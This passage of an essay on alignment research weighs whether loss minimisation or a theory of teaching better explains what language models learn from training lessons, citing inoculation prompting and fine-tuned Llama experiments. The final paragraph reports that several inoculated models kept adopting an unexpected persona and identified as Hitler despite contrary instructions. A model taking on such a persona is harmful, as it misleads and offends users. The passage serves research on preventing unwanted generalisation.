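On one reading, loss minimisation explains how machines learn from teachers. The meta-learning argument shows why a good predictor of text should adapt to a lesson in its prompt. More optimisation on lessons improved models that had adapted poorly. The size of the loss also explains much of the effect of inoculation prompting, without reference to how the model interprets the teacher's intentions.

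On the other reading, minimising loss builds a learner, but we need another theory to predict what it will learn from a given lesson. The two Llama models were trained with the same loss function and on the same conversations about cheese. A defender can correctly reply that the earlier documents were training data too, but to predict which model would prefer cheaper furniture, a researcher has to know which reason each set of documents gave for the preferences. The explanation for the classroom result likewise refers to an assistant's intentions. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) finds that a Bayes-optimal model of teaching, originally built for people, is mostly the best description of language models that act as teachers.

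Both readings can be right. Someone may know that a student works only for marks and still not know how she will interpret a hint. The meta-learning argument has the same limitation, because the posterior probability of a task depends on how the lessons in the training text were produced. To apply the argument to a new lesson, we need a model of teachers like the one Shafto and colleagues proposed.

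Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with a theory of teaching, though. A pupil who took "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the reason for some odd answers would not give those answers after being told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Several of the inoculated models still did, identifying themselves as Hitler. They had partly learned to associate the behaviour with the wording of the instruction, regardless of its meaning.
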